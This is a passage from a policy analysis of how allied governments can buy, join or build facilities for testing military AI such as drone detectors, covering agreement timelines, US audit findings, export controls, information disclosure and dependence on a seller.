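The last step before a purchased trial is usually quick. DOT&E's lists for fiscal 2018, 2019 (*International Test and Evaluation (IT&E)*) and 2021 (*International Test and Evaluation Program*) give exact dates for 27 arrangements, annexes and amendments. The median wait between a document's date and the first day of testing was 17 days, and the longest was about seven months.

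Three of the 27 tests started before the date on the document that authorised them. For example, Canada's validation of a simulation system ran from 17 to 28 September 2018, but the arrangement is dated 27 September. Signing seems to be a formality that comes after the partners have agreed on a plan and booked the range. The lists do not show how long that earlier work took.

Two other cases show how a test can slip. DOT&E's *International Test and Evaluation (IT&E)* for fiscal 2020 reports that British and American officials had largely finished planning a trial of Sky Sabre, a British air-defence missile, by September 2020. The United Kingdom needed the trial urgently, but the pandemic restricted travel and range time, and the missile did not reach the White Sands range in New Mexico until June 2021. In September 2021 the Pentagon approved in principle a US Air Force experiment with another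 air-defence system at a Norwegian range. The two sides still had to negotiate the project arrangement, and none appears in DOT&E's lists for the next three fiscal years.

The time needed for security clearance is harder to estimate because DOT&E publishes no figures for it. Most tests under the five-nation memorandum of 2015 are unclassified, although the partners can run tests classified as high as top secret if they can justify it. An unclassified trial would save the country of six million some time, but the country probably couldn't use its military radar recordings in it. American officials may also have to approve the release of sensitive technology.

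### Countries that still need a memorandum

In fiscal 2018, DOT&E opened talks on a Transatlantic memorandum with France, Germany, Italy and the United Kingdom. All four already had bilateral test memorandums with the United States, so the negotiators had working texts to start from. They were still negotiating in fiscal 2020. The memorandum took effect on 20 January 2021 and runs until January 2046. The talks took between 28 and 40 months, depending on the month they began.

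The delay did little harm to these four countries because their bilateral memorandums stayed in force, so they could keep ordering tests. A country without a memorandum has no agreement under which to order tests while it negotiates.

The new memorandum also did not lead quickly to new tests. DOT&E listed 33 arrangements as in effect in fiscal 2024, more than three years after the memorandum, but none covers the Transatlantic partners as a group. DOT&E designed the memorandum so that more countries could join, but says it still had the same members in fiscal 2023.

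Countries that had no testing agreement with the United States have had mixed results in getting one. In its report for fiscal 2022, DOT&E listed Japan, South Korea and the Czech Republic as countries it meant to negotiate with. Japan signed on 20 March 2024, about 18 months after that fiscal year ended (DOT&E, 2024). South Korea needed a broader agreement with the United States before talks on testing could begin. Neither South Korea nor the Czech Republic had a memorandum by the end of fiscal 2024.

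DOT&E also planned a memorandum with DIANA, which could have connected DIANA's test centres to the American pay-per-use system. By fiscal 2024, the United States still had only two multilateral test memorandums, the five-nation and the Transatlantic.

### What American auditors found

The Pentagon also has to approve agreements with foreign partners. The fullest account of how long this takes is *International Agreements* (August 2026), a study by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress.

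The auditors asked the Army, Navy and Air Force to list every acquisition-related arrangement they made with foreign partners in fiscal years 2021 to 2025. They counted the types that can involve money: memorandums, project agreements, equipment transfers and agreements on reciprocal use of test facilities. They left out working groups, information exchanges and anything that another part of the Pentagon led. They checked the lists against signed documents where they could, and converted the values to 2025 dollars. The review times came from a tracking system run by the Pentagon's acquisition office and from the Air Force's and Navy's own calculations. Much of the explanation for the numbers came from interviews with officials, so it is less certain than the numbers.

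The three services made 303 arrangements worth $64 billion in the five years. The number peaked at 73 in fiscal 2022 and fell about 21 per cent, to 58, in fiscal 2025. Their value fell 87 per cent from fiscal 2021 to fiscal 2025, mostly because the Air Force's arrangements fell from $18.4 billion to $223 million. The number of arrangements is a better guide for testing than their value, because one large weapons project can be worth more than hundreds of weeks on a range.

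Reviews at the top level of the Pentagon typically took 3 to 15 months, against a goal of 90 days or fewer. The goal covers two submissions, one for permission to negotiate an agreement and one for permission to conclude it, but not the services' own reviews or their negotiations with the foreign partner. Two memorandums the Pentagon had marked urgent also missed the goal by a wide margin. The Air Force had at least 24 arrangements waiting for approval, some of them since 2023.

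Poor drafts were part of the problem. From fiscal 2023 to fiscal 2025, the acquisition office sent back about half of all memorandums and project agreements for significant revision. The office had not examined why, and the services could not see its data. Officials also described the legal review as a bottleneck. Even a small change by the Pentagon's lawyers could force a service to renegotiate a text that the foreign partner had already accepted.

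Another cause was a hiring freeze, which left posts for senior negotiators empty. Pentagon officials also began a pause of at least six months in January 2025 to check whether certain arrangements fitted the new administration's priorities. GAO recommended that the Pentagon tell the services promptly about changes to the rules and take a more systematic approach to such problems. The Pentagon agreed, but GAO still lists both recommendations as open.

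A change in the cost-sharing rules did the most to drive partners away. Until fiscal 2023, the Pentagon approved project agreements whose partners shared costs equitably, so a small country could pay less than a large one. Its lawyers then began advising that partners must pay equal amounts unless the Secretary of Defense or a delegate approved an exception. The services found out case by case, and the Pentagon did not update its written guidance until 2026. Some partners could not afford an equal share and withdrew. The services never asked for an exception, and their officials told GAO that having to ask had discouraged them from pursuing such agreements.

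The law is more flexible than that advice suggests. *Title 10* of the U.S. Code requires partners in cooperative research and development to share costs "on an equitable basis". In 2021 Congress added a provision allowing unequal shares if the secretary or a delegate determines in writing that they have strategic value for the United States or another partner. The lawyers seem to have inferred from this exception that shares must otherwise be equal. But contributions other than cash also count, so a small country might make up an equal share with land, airspace or labelled recordings.

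### Which findings apply to buying a test

The equal-sharing rule covers projects to develop new equipment or modify existing equipment for American needs, not pay-per-use tests. A different section of the U.S. Code governs reciprocal use of test facilities. It requires the visitor to pay the host's direct costs, so there is no shared cost to split.

It is less clear how the rule applies to cooperative tests. DOT&E describes their costs as shared equitably, and GAO did not examine them separately. The rule could greatly affect a joint test bed if the United States joined it as a research and development project. In the cost model, the country of six million pays about three times as much towards the fixed cost when it is split equally as when it is split by the size of each economy.

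GAO's findings on delay are harder to apply to reciprocal-use agreements. GAO counted these agreements among the 303, but DOT&E runs the programme and its director signs the project arrangements. GAO gave no separate review time for reciprocal-use agreements. Its finding about revisions covers memorandums and project agreements, which it categorised separately from reciprocal use. It also did not say which arrangements officials paused in 2025.

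DOT&E's own figures do not show the same decline. It approved nine documents in fiscal 2022, two of which it had also counted the year before, then 12 in fiscal 2023 and 16 in fiscal 2024. These numbers are weak evidence of growth because they are small and include annexes and amendments. But they suggest that allies who already had memorandums could still order tests at the usual rate. The legal bottleneck may well affect DOT&E's documents too, since the Pentagon's lawyers review many kinds of international arrangements.

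DOT&E also has a staffing problem. On 27 May 2025 the Secretary of Defense ordered the office to cut its workforce and drop any function that was redundant or not required by law, according to a separate GAO review (2026). By law the secretary "may" make reciprocal-use agreements, so a future director could treat foreign testing as optional. GAO found that the cuts limited how deeply and broadly the office could oversee American weapons programmes, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). It is not known whether the cuts have also slowed tests for allies.

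### Adding up the stages

The table combines these times, in months. For the project arrangement, it uses GAO's range of 3 to 15 months, which may be too long for a simple test and too short for one that needs long negotiations. The shortest time for a new umbrella memorandum comes from Japan and the longest from the Transatlantic talks. The three years for construction is an invented figure, and is short compared with the time the European wind tunnel in Cologne took. The table assumes that security clearance happens during the other stages.

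| Stage | Buy, with a memorandum in force | Buy, with no memorandum yet | Build a joint test bed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Umbrella memorandum or founding agreement | 0 | 18–40 | 28–40 |
| Project arrangement | 3–15 | 3–15 | 0 |
| Construction | 0 | 0 | 36 |
| Wait for the trial | 0–7 | 0–7 | 0–7 |
| Total | 3–22 | 21–62 | 64–83 |

A country with a memorandum can therefore expect a test within about two years at worst, while a country without one may wait five years. If that second country's negotiations go badly, it may not get a test much sooner than countries whose negotiations to found a joint test bed go well.

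A network of existing sites can start sooner than either. The Finnish range held its first event in December 2025, six months after the countries behind NATO's Innovation Ranges signed their letter of intent. But a ministry needs the host to give it a place. Companies may also be fast. The CDAO promised American agencies that they could order an AI test in less than 90 days.

The country of six million retrains its detector every quarter, so the detector would go through one to seven new versions before its first purchased test if the country had a memorandum, seven to 20 if it did not, and at least 21 before a joint test bed opened. An arrangement that named one version would probably be out of date by the time anyone signed it. The arrangement should name the detector and the kinds of test it needs, and leave the version to an annex.

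Annexes seem to work at roughly the right speed. Germany signed annexes to its chemical defence arrangement in August 2022, November 2022 and August 2023, and three more in fiscal 2024, or about one every four months. Its tests were similar and all took place at Dugway in Utah, which must have helped.

Amendments could be much slower. GAO found that the acquisition office had begun to require six months' notice, instead of 60 days, for an amendment that changes an arrangement's scope, duration or value. If the same rule applied to DOT&E's arrangements, the detector would go through two new versions during the notice period alone. The country of six million should therefore ask for a broad scope and a high spending limit at the start.

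### The argument over interim use

Stanley-Lockman suggested buying tests as a stopgap until joint test beds are running. On the times above, if the country of six million gets its first purchased test after one year and the joint test bed opens after six, the stopgap might have to last about five years. Under the cost model, the country could run 20 campaigns in that time for €7.5 million, which is less than it would pay for one year as an equal partner in the joint test bed. The stopgap is worth that money because it would provide five years of evidence about a system that is guarding airfields.

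The early tests would also help the partners design the joint test bed. Before they have worked together, they can only guess which data they will be willing to exchange. After a year of trials, they might find that they will all share a drone's flight path and the time of the alarm, but not the raw radar signal. They would also know which equipment and sites they had needed most often. If 15 of the 20 campaigns needed jamming and only two needed a coast, the partners could buy jammers and rent a coastal site.

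The missile-defence trials at the Hebrides range are an example of this kind of learning, because problems with the existing agreement showed the partners what they needed in a new one. DOT&E cited the difficulty of sharing the 2017 results under a bilateral arrangement as a reason for the Transatlantic memorandum, which it expected to simplify later trials with several countries.

Later events support the opposing argument. The United States and the United Kingdom kept using the bilateral arrangement and amended it for the exercises of 2019, 2021, 2023 and 2025, the last two after the Transatlantic memorandum had taken effect. They may have had good reasons, since the exercises include countries outside the memorandum and changing a familiar arrangement takes work. Still, the repeated amendments show that a temporary solution can last once people know how to use it.

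More directly, a working stopgap also weakens the case for building by making delay easier to defend. In the cost model, each year of delay saves an equal partner €8.9 million, because buying tests costs €1.5 million and membership costs €10.4 million. A minister who has purchased tests can postpone the joint test bed again and point to this quarter's results, rather than having to explain why nobody is checking the detector.

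Buyers may also become tied to the seller's methods. For example, the US Army agreed to transfer test equipment to Germany, and Canada tests electronic-warfare equipment near Ottawa with Pentagon-owned software. Both countries get results that the Americans can readily understand. But if Germany later joined a European test bed that used other instruments, it would have to convert its old records, repeat some tests or maintain two systems. Each further year of testing on the seller's equipment would add to that work.

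This second objection is stronger for AI than for rifles or protective clothing. A ministry judges a new version of a detector by comparing it with the previous version, and the comparison works only if the test stays the same. A ministry that changes test beds has to run at least one old version at both sites to connect the two series of results. It can do this only if it kept the old version and the seller lets it take the test data away.

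### What joint trials without a joint facility left behind

Allies have already tested AI together at borrowed sites. In November 2022 a team of 30 British and American specialists took a shared AI toolbox to Project Convergence, a US Army exercise at Fort Irwin in California. Four weeks later, some of them used it again on Salisbury Plain in England, as Dstl's *UK and US research labs conduct back-to-back AI demonstrations* reported. (Dstl is the British defence ministry's science laboratory.)

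The toolbox combined data from both countries' drones and ground vehicles, software for labelling the data, and powerful portable computers for training and retraining models in the field. In England the team retrained a model at a ground station and sent the new version to a swarm of British drones in flight. Partners could not write a project arrangement or annex quickly enough for updates like that, so they have to agree beforehand on an automatic test that each new version must pass, and on who may stop an update that fails.

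The toolbox had a test and evaluation process, according to the US Air Force Research Laboratory's *US, UK partnership demonstrates artificial intelligence technology*. The team also wrote model cards describing what each algorithm did well and badly, so that users would understand the risk of using it for something else. Neither laboratory's account gives error rates or the criteria for passing. The trials demonstrated a method but provide little evidence of how well the models performed.

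They support the claim that early trials teach partners what to build. Within a month, the team took lessons from a Californian desert to an English plain. Todd Robinson, who led the British side, said that the first deployment had revealed more problems to research and that it was important to trial AI more regularly. The two countries also depended less on a seller because they had developed the toolbox together.

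The lasting results were software, data, model cards and a group of people who had worked together. The sites remained national. The partnership agreement behind the trials also covered research on how to test AI, but only for a fixed term, which Dstl gives as five years and AFRL as four. The agreement was already in force in November 2022, so it will end by November 2027 unless the two governments renew it.

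Australia took part in the trials that followed under AUKUS. In England in April 2023, the three countries exchanged AI models and retrained them during flights. Later that year they tested robotic vehicles under electronic attack in South Australia, and in 2024 they took AI-equipped drones to Project Convergence in the United States. Each trial used a partner's existing site. The trials show that three allies can exchange models and move a test from country to country, which removes one practical objection to a joint test bed. As far as the public record shows, they have not produced a permanent test staff or a place where a ministry could book a retest every quarter.

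The trials suggest that working together at borrowed sites does not by itself lead to a shared test bed, but they do not show that the trials prevented the partners from building one. There is no public sign that the United Kingdom and the United States, or the three AUKUS countries, planned a joint AI test bed and then gave it up. Other allies that held no such trials have not built one either.

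### What a stopgap needs

A stopgap meant to lead to a longer-term arrangement needs an end date. Umbrella memorandums last for decades, so the date should go in the project arrangement. The country of six million and its neighbours could agree to buy tests for five years and to decide after three whether to fund a joint test bed, look for another seller or keep buying. They should base that decision on a few facts, such as how many campaigns each country ran, how often the range turned them away and what equipment it lacked.

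The decision has to come well before the end date, because renewals take time. In its report for fiscal 2022, DOT&E announced that the United States would open negotiations with the Netherlands to update their test memorandum. The amendment took effect on 22 January 2024, according to the U.S. State Department's *Defense* (2024), and the old memorandum would have expired the following month. If the partners have started building but construction is late, they should be able to keep buying tests past the end date until the site opens, because a gap in testing would harm the countries that had kept their promise.

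The partners need shared records from the first trial onwards. Each record should state the software version, drone types, weather, jamming and definition of a detection, and should include failures. The project arrangement should let the customer pass these records to named future partners. Otherwise, the countries that later set up a joint test bed will each have results that the others are not allowed to see.

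The ministry also needs the recordings, the labels, the drones' true positions and the scoring software in a form that another site can use, and the right to take them there. If an ally refuses to release recordings from its military radar, the ministry can bring its own radar to each purchased trial and record the same flights. The fee would probably be a little higher, but after three years of quarterly trials the ministry would have 12 sets of recordings to bring to a joint test bed.

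## What governments will commit, reveal and depend on

A government can turn down a test for political reasons even if it can afford the test and is willing to wait for it. It may not want to tie up money for years, let foreigners see where its system fails, or rely on a seller that could stop selling. Buying tests requires the smallest commitment but leaves a country heavily dependent on others. How much a test reveals depends largely on who runs the software and who keeps the scores.

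### Committing money for years

The country of six million can buy four test campaigns a year with one line in its own defence budget. The cost model puts these at €1.5 million a year, which the ministry might find in its existing testing budget without a debate in parliament. An equal partner in a joint test bed has to provide €10.4 million a year for as long as the facility lasts, and every other partner's parliament has to approve a similar sum.

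Getting all of those approvals is hard. If each of four parliaments has an 80 per cent chance of agreeing to pay its share, and they decide independently, the chance that all four agree is only 41 per cent. In practice they watch one another, so approval by the largest partner makes the others more confident, and a delay by one gives the rest a reason to wait.

The partners also have to agree on who benefits. The host country gets the construction work and the permanent jobs, and its companies have the range close by. Other governments must explain to their voters why the money is going abroad, which is one reason they demand *juste retour*, a share of the contracts in proportion to what they pay in. Giving a country's companies the contract for the range's radars or simulator might win over its parliament, but the partners then can't simply choose the best or cheapest supplier.

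A purchase avoids these negotiations, but it is as easy to stop as to start. The ministry can end it by not signing the next quarter's annex. It has no staff to dismiss or partners to compensate, and few people will defend a small budget line for foreign testing. A partner leaving a joint test bed has to meet the agreed exit terms and answer to its allies, while people in the host region fight to keep their jobs. The commitments that make a joint test bed slow to start therefore protect it from closure later, though they can also keep a poor facility open.

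The seller can stop selling just as easily. A long contract with guaranteed purchases would bind both sides, but parliament might then have to approve several years of spending, and the purchase would lose part of its political advantage.

In a network of test sites, each government spends most of its money on a site in its own territory, and that spending is easier to justify at home. But the governments commit little to one another, and one that runs short of range time can put its own forces first.

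### What a test reveals

A good test finds the conditions in which a system fails, so a full report on a drone detector would also show an enemy how to fly past it. Suppose the country of six million takes its detector to an ally's range and runs the software on its own computer. The host's instruments record the path of every drone and can also record the detector's radar signal. But the host cannot tell which drones the detector missed unless the visitors share its alarms, which they must do if the host's staff are to score the trial.

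Handing over the software reveals much more, because the host could then run it against any recordings as often as it liked. Repeated queries can sometimes show whether a particular recording was in the training data, which may tell the host what the ministry's radars have seen. The visitors also learn how the host's jammers behave and which drones it flies to imitate an enemy's, and the host may consider that more sensitive than the visitors' results.

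The permanent staff of a joint test bed see results from every partner. If five countries each test a detector every quarter for three years, the test bed will hold 60 sets of results, and one leak could expose the defences of all five. Partners may also be commercial rivals. If two of them make detectors for export, one could lose an order because of its ranking on the common test set.

A company that runs the tests may also work for another government or make a competing product. The contract can forbid it to reuse what it learns, but the ministry cannot easily check whether it complies. The ministry may also not be free to hand over the model, since its developer often owns the rights to the data and could refuse to let a competitor examine it.

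| Arrangement | What others can learn about the detector | What the ministry can learn about others |
|---|---|---|
| Buying from an ally | The host sees the drones' paths and the radar signal, and every miss if it scores the trial | How the host's jammers and target drones behave |
| Hiring a company | The company sees whatever it runs or scores, which may include the model itself | The company's methods, as far as the contract allows |
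| Joint test bed | The common staff see the results for every version, and partners see what their agreement allows | The other partners' results, under the same agreement |
| Network of national facilities | Each owner sees the trials at its own site, and the common office may see all the scores | Conditions and equipment at several sites |

### American rules on sharing

Allies that test with American forces may need the US government's permission to see sensitive technology and information. GAO's *Technology Release and Foreign Disclosure* (2026) describes how the Pentagon decides whether to grant it. The auditors read policies and an internal Pentagon report from December 2024, interviewed officials, and attended a course for disclosure officers. They studied arms sales, about 7,000 of which go through such reviews each year. But the same national policy applies when the United States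 shares classified military information with foreign governments in other settings, so a trial with classified jammers would probably raise similar questions.

A review starts with a disclosure officer in the military service that owns the technology, who looks for an existing policy or precedent for sharing it with the recipient country. This search can take from a few days to a year, though officials estimated that delays affect fewer than 10 per cent of requests. If the officer finds neither, the service has to adopt a policy or send the request to specialised reviewers. GAO's examples of these specialised reviews cover stealth, secure communications, night vision, satellite positioning and missile technology, but not AI. Any reviewer involved can block a request, and no single office has authority over them all. Officials often try to change a blocked request so that everyone can accept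 it.

Precedents could help a country that retests often. One official estimated that more than 70 per cent of cases win approval because they continue earlier sales, for example by updating technology that the partner already has. Delays usually occur when the Pentagon shares something new, so the first American trial of the detector might be slow to win approval, but trials of later versions against the same jammers should be easier to approve. The Pentagon also writes some policies in advance for particular technologies and groups of countries. If it did so for AI tests, allies would not have to wait for officials to decide each case.

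The reviewers are short of staff. Six of the ten organisations that the Pentagon surveyed had missed deadlines, and the Navy estimated that it lacked 126 full-time employees. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, officials cut some reviews from the usual year to weeks by working overtime and setting other cases aside. In a similar crisis, an ally's routine quarterly test would probably have to wait. The ally might not learn why, since the reasons can be too secret to share even with the officer handling the request.

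By May 2026 the Pentagon had completed 26 of 33 planned reforms and expected to finish the rest by November. It was still developing common measures of how long reviews take, so many of the study's figures are officials' estimates.

US export controls apply when an ally hires an American company. The rule, eCFR's *§ 120.32 Defense service*, treats help with testing a military product as a controlled service, whether the work takes place in the United States or abroad. An American company could therefore need a licence to test the country's detector even if it shipped no equipment.

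The United States has relaxed these controls for its AUKUS partners. Since September 2024, approved users in Australia and the United Kingdom have been able to exchange many military goods, data and services with American companies without a licence. The State Department's *International Traffic in Arms Regulations* (2025) made the exemption final in December 2025. By then, more than 700 organisations in the two countries had been approved.

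The exemption would simplify an AI test among the three countries, but it does not cover every case. Its main provision applies only on their territory, so a trial at a Norwegian range would need another legal basis. Canada is not covered, though it has separate exemptions. The State Department compared three months of licence requests for Australia and the United Kingdom with its list of excluded technology and estimated that about 18 per cent would not qualify. It processed those requests in 16.6 days on average, whereas Pentagon reviews of new agreements can take months.

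The list of exclusions, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Supplement No. 2 to Part 126*, does not mention AI. It includes some classified countermeasures, so a trial against classified American jammers might still need a licence. An older list for defence trade with the United Kingdom, *Supplement No. 1 to Part 126*, included advanced sensor fusion and some automatic target recognition for groups of autonomous systems, so it might have covered a detector that combines radar and camera feeds. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) noted that the final AUKUS rule did not shorten the newer list.

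During the consultation on the rule, a commenter described a case close to testing-as-a-service, in which the Australian defence department hires an American company to advise it on classified electronic equipment and the company supplies no American hardware or technical data. The State Department replied that even in this case the exemption does not cover classified services for such equipment, but that a service is not classified merely because the company handles classified information. A ministry would need to find out how American officials classify the testing itself before signing a contract.

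American help can also come with lasting conditions. Products made with technical data or services supplied under the exemption remain subject to American rules on re-export. If American testers helped correct a detector, its owner might need Washington's permission to sell or lend the new version to a fourth country.

### Ways to reveal less

Allies can reveal less by keeping the test data secret, keeping the model at home or shortening the report. Each of these makes the test less informative or harder to check.

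A sealed test set is a collection of recordings that the tester never releases. A ministry sends in its detector and receives a score. This protects the tester's recordings and stops developers from training on them. But the ministry has to trust the tester with its software, and its engineers cannot examine the recordings that the detector got wrong. If the tester mistakenly labelled a helicopter as a drone, the ministry could not tell.

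Repeated use also weakens a sealed set. A ministry that submits 20 slightly different versions of its detector and keeps the one with the highest score has partly tuned the detector to recordings the ministry has never seen. The tester can limit attempts and replace some recordings each year, though new ones cost money and make scores harder to compare over time.

If the tester instead sends recordings and scoring software to the ministry, the model never leaves the ministry's computers. The tester then gives up its recordings, and an ally reading the results has to trust that the ministry tested the version it plans to field. A digital fingerprint, a short code calculated from the software file, can help because it changes if anyone alters the file. An ally could also send an observer. But neither proves that the developers had not already trained on the recordings. Whoever runs the range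 for a live trial can also still see how the detector behaves.

A report limited to pass or fail hides weaknesses from allies as well as enemies. Suppose a range flies five types of drone 40 times each and sets the pass mark at 85 per cent. Detector A misses four drones of each type, while detector B misses 20 of one type and none of the others. Both find 180 of the 200 drones, or 90 per cent, so both pass. Yet an enemy could get half its drones past detector B by using that one type, and a neighbouring air-defence battery told only that the detector had passed would not know to watch for it. Such a report also hides decline, because a detector that scores 95, 91 and 87 per cent in successive quarters passes every time, although it may well fail the next test.

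Allies could report a pass or fail for each type of drone. The report would show that Detector B fails on one type, so the neighbour could cover the gap with another sensor, but anyone who stole the report would know which drone to send. The best level of detail depends on the reader. The owner's engineers need a record of every miss, and a battery that acts on the detector's alarms needs results by drone type. A country that is only deciding whether to let the system join an exercise may need just a simple pass.

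Stanley-Lockman describes another option, synthetic data, which has the same structure as real sensor recordings but does not reveal their characteristics. Allies could share it more freely, but a good score on synthetic data shows only that the detector can handle artificial cases.

She also gives examples of countries that began with less sensitive subjects. In 2019 the JAIC and Singapore's defence technology agency chose humanitarian assistance and disaster relief for a joint AI project. An American–Israeli agreement from 1970 covered exchanges on software development methods. Allies could follow these examples by first testing a system that finds damaged buildings after an earthquake and then using the same procedures to test a drone detector.

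### Depending on the seller

A country that buys tests from an ally depends on the ally's staff, and a government can cut those staff quickly, as the Pentagon showed in 2025. On 27 May, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered DOT&E, which administers the American agreements on test facilities, to shrink to 30 civilians and 15 military staff. The office then had 94 people, 82 of them civilians (Military Times, 2025).

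The Department of Defense's order, *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), gave the Pentagon seven days to notify the dismissed civilians and end the office's contractor support. Hegseth expected the changes to save more than $300 million a year. Defense One's *Hegseth halves staff of Pentagon’s testing-oversight office* (2025) reported that former officials thought the cut might lower the quality of the office's second opinions but might not affect safety.

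A year later, GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) used staffing records and interviews to examine the effects. According to Breaking Defense, the auditors counted 126 authorised civilian posts before the order, of which 106 were filled, so the cut may have been deeper than the earlier figures suggested. The office later regained some posts and had 45 for civilians by January 2026. The number of weapons programmes it oversaw fell from 265 in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025. Staff cuts do not explain the whole drop, because the Pentagon had cancelled or merged some programmes.

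Staff told GAO that they had to oversee more programmes, work in fields they did not know well, or both. One gap in expertise was electronic warfare, which a trial of a drone detector under jamming would need. Staff also had trouble accessing test data for about two months, because the Pentagon had stopped work on a support contract with the company that managed it. If even the Pentagon can have trouble accessing test records, a foreign customer that leaves its only copy with the seller takes a considerable risk.

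The review concerned oversight of American weapons. The military services run most of the ranges, so the order did not directly take away places to test. But DOT&E now has fewer people to arrange access for allies.

Allies can also see less of what the office does. In a letter published in August 2026, Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross, both Democrats, asked Hegseth to reverse the cuts (Senator Warren's office, 2026). They noted that Congress had already told the Pentagon to request enough money for DOT&E to do its legal duties. They also objected that the office had removed all its unclassified annual reports from its website by 31 July, a step also covered in *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (Terrill, 2026). Those reports listed the tests that allies had arranged with the United States. Without them, a country thinking of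 buying a test will find it harder to learn what others have bought.

A seller's willingness to help can change as quickly as its capacity. In December 2024, Canadian, British and Australian forces joined a US Air Force experiment at Nellis Air Force Base in Nevada, where they used AI to help find targets such as mobile missile launchers. A Canadian major led one of the multinational teams. The Air Force planned four similar exercises for 2025 and was building a shared space for developing software, according to Defense One's *Canada, other allies play a key role in some military AI experiments*.

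By early 2025, however, President Trump was repeatedly threatening to make Canada the 51st American state. His administration had also cut back intelligence sharing with Ukraine and barred other allies from passing on American intelligence, before reversing the decision. Vincent Rigby, a former intelligence adviser to Canada's prime minister, feared that intelligence would become "a negotiating tool".

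American officers still praised the partnership, and Defense One did not report that the dispute had stopped any experiment, which suggests that the partnership was strained but had not broken down. A seller is also less likely to turn away a customer that has something it needs. The officers had practical reasons of this kind to continue, because the partners brought skilled operators and data, and might later contribute sensors.

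Disputes unrelated to testing can also reduce a seller's goodwill. In June 2026, the Council on Foreign Relations' *In Ankara, Europe Faces an Accelerating U.S. Decoupling From NATO* linked a faster American pullback from European security to a rift over the war against Iran. NATO's secretary-general, Mark Rutte, said that Europe was spending more to end "the overreliance on one ally" (Stars and Stripes, 2026).

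Testing is a small part of that effort. Europe had more than 100 test facilities in 2021, according to Stanley-Lockman, and the European Defence Agency had a mandate to harmonise them. Since 2025 Europeans have added the agency's first experimentation campaign, the NATO pilot ranges and DIANA's site in Gdansk. A European ministry now has more places to test a detector without going to the United States.

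These steps do not yet make Europe independent in AI testing. The pilot ranges belong to a NATO programme, and Latvia opened its AI test centre with American participation. More ranges alone would not supply the data and specialists that AI testing needs.

### When a large partner leaves

Supporters of joint test beds can cite these events as a reason to own a share of a facility, but pooled projects can also collapse when a large partner leaves. In 2023 NATO announced plans to replace its ageing surveillance aircraft with six Boeing E-7 Wedgetails, and a group of seven countries led the decision-making. The United States left the group in July 2025, and that November the other six dropped the purchase, as AFP's *NATO allies ditch Boeing for new surveillance planes* (2025) reported.

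The Dutch defence ministry said of NATO's cancelled plan to buy E-7 aircraft that, without the Americans, "both the strategic and financial foundations were lost" (Air & Space Forces Magazine, *NATO Cancels Plan to Buy E-7 Wedgetails*). The allies still wanted to buy together, but they had to start again with another supplier. NATO later provisionally chose an aircraft from Sweden's Saab, with deliveries possible from 2030, Reuters reported.

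A departure can also make a test bed too expensive for the remaining partners. For the five countries that share costs in the proportions 40, 25, 15, 12 and 8 per cent, the square-root rule gives a fixed cost of about €44.7 million a year, of which the country of six million people pays €3.6 million. If the largest partner leaves and the cost stays the same, everyone else's bill rises by two-thirds, and the country of six million pays €6 million. Another partner may then leave, which would raise the bills again.

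A working test bed is still less fragile than an order for aircraft, because the site, instruments and data can remain after a partner leaves. A closer comparison is NATO's 30 Centres of Excellence, expert bodies that participating countries pay for to train staff and test new concepts. In January 2026 the Pentagon planned to reduce its staff there by not replacing people when their postings ended, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The wider cut to NATO advisory groups affected about 200 military personnel. Defence24's commentary *The U.S. is sharply reducing its presence in NATO* reported that the United States later decided to leave about a dozen of the centres, and predicted that those centres would continue with less expertise and influence.

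A joint test bed could probably survive losing a member in much the same way, unless that member was the host. If the largest partner is also the host, its departure could take away the range, many of the staff and perhaps the data. The partners can reduce this risk by choosing a smaller country as host and keeping copies of the shared data in at least two countries.

A buyer can protect itself by using two sellers. In the cost model, arranging access to a second facility adds €0.5 million a year, which brings the cost of four campaigns to €2 million. The country of six million could run three campaigns at one range and one at the other. If the first seller withdrew, the country would already have an agreement, cleared staff and some results at the second range. The two sellers should answer to different governments, because otherwise a quarrel with one government could close both ranges.

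## What smaller countries can buy, join or build

A second seller protects a country against losing access to tests, but the country's defence ministry still needs its own testers to judge whether either seller tested the right things. A small country has to decide how much of the work its own testers should do and how much to leave to others.

### The case for testing at home

A country that cannot test has to trust the tests it buys. Suppose the country of six million receives a report that its drone detector found 180 of 200 drones. The report may be right, but the test range could have counted alarms that came too late to help, flown only the easiest routes or loaded last quarter's software by mistake. A ministry without evaluators could not check for these problems and probably would not know to ask about them. If it bought a second test elsewhere and got a different score, it could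 not tell which to believe.

Some conditions may also be missing from every other country's data. The country's ports may have more gulls than any test range its allies own, and its radars may be a make that few other armies bought. Software that transcribes military radio also has to handle the national language, regional accents and soldiers' slang over a bad connection, and larger allies have little reason to record this speech.

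Rules of engagement also matter, because they affect how sure the detector must be before it raises an alarm. Suppose, for illustration, that a sensitive setting detects 95 per cent of drones and gives 300 false alarms a week, while a cautious setting detects 80 per cent and gives 20. The sensitive setting may suit a power station that sends a patrol after each alarm, but an airport that closes its runway each time probably could not tolerate so many false alarms. A foreign range can measure the detector's performance on both settings, but the country has to choose between them.

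Test results can carry over poorly from one place to another. Occam Industries, a British start-up that makes AI software for drones, arrived in Ukraine with European-made systems that did well in early tests but were badly suited to the front, according to Kohanets in *Ukraine Emerges as Global Battlefield Lab for Next-Generation Drone Warfare*. The company now puts its software on Ukrainian drones.

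None of this justifies a full national test bed. The cost model puts the price at €20.4 million a year, or €5.1 million for each of the country's four annual campaigns, and the range would be unused for most of the year.

A small country's own testing team would also struggle to keep its staff. People who know how to attack a machine-learning model are scarce, and companies and larger allies compete for them. Those who stayed would test the same detector repeatedly and see few of the ways such systems fail. A foreign team that tests dozens of systems might recognise a fault at once. In a small country, the specialists may also know one another well or have helped build the system they are judging, in which case an outside tester would be more independent.

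These objections apply mainly to the range and the red team. Checking a seller's report and recording the local sky take far fewer people.

### The least a competent buyer needs

About five evaluators might be enough, such as a statistician, a machine-learning engineer, a radar specialist, an officer who has used the detector in service and someone to look after the data. They would write the questions for each purchased test, watch the trial and read the raw records. They should not report to the office that buys the detector, because that office wants the purchase to succeed.

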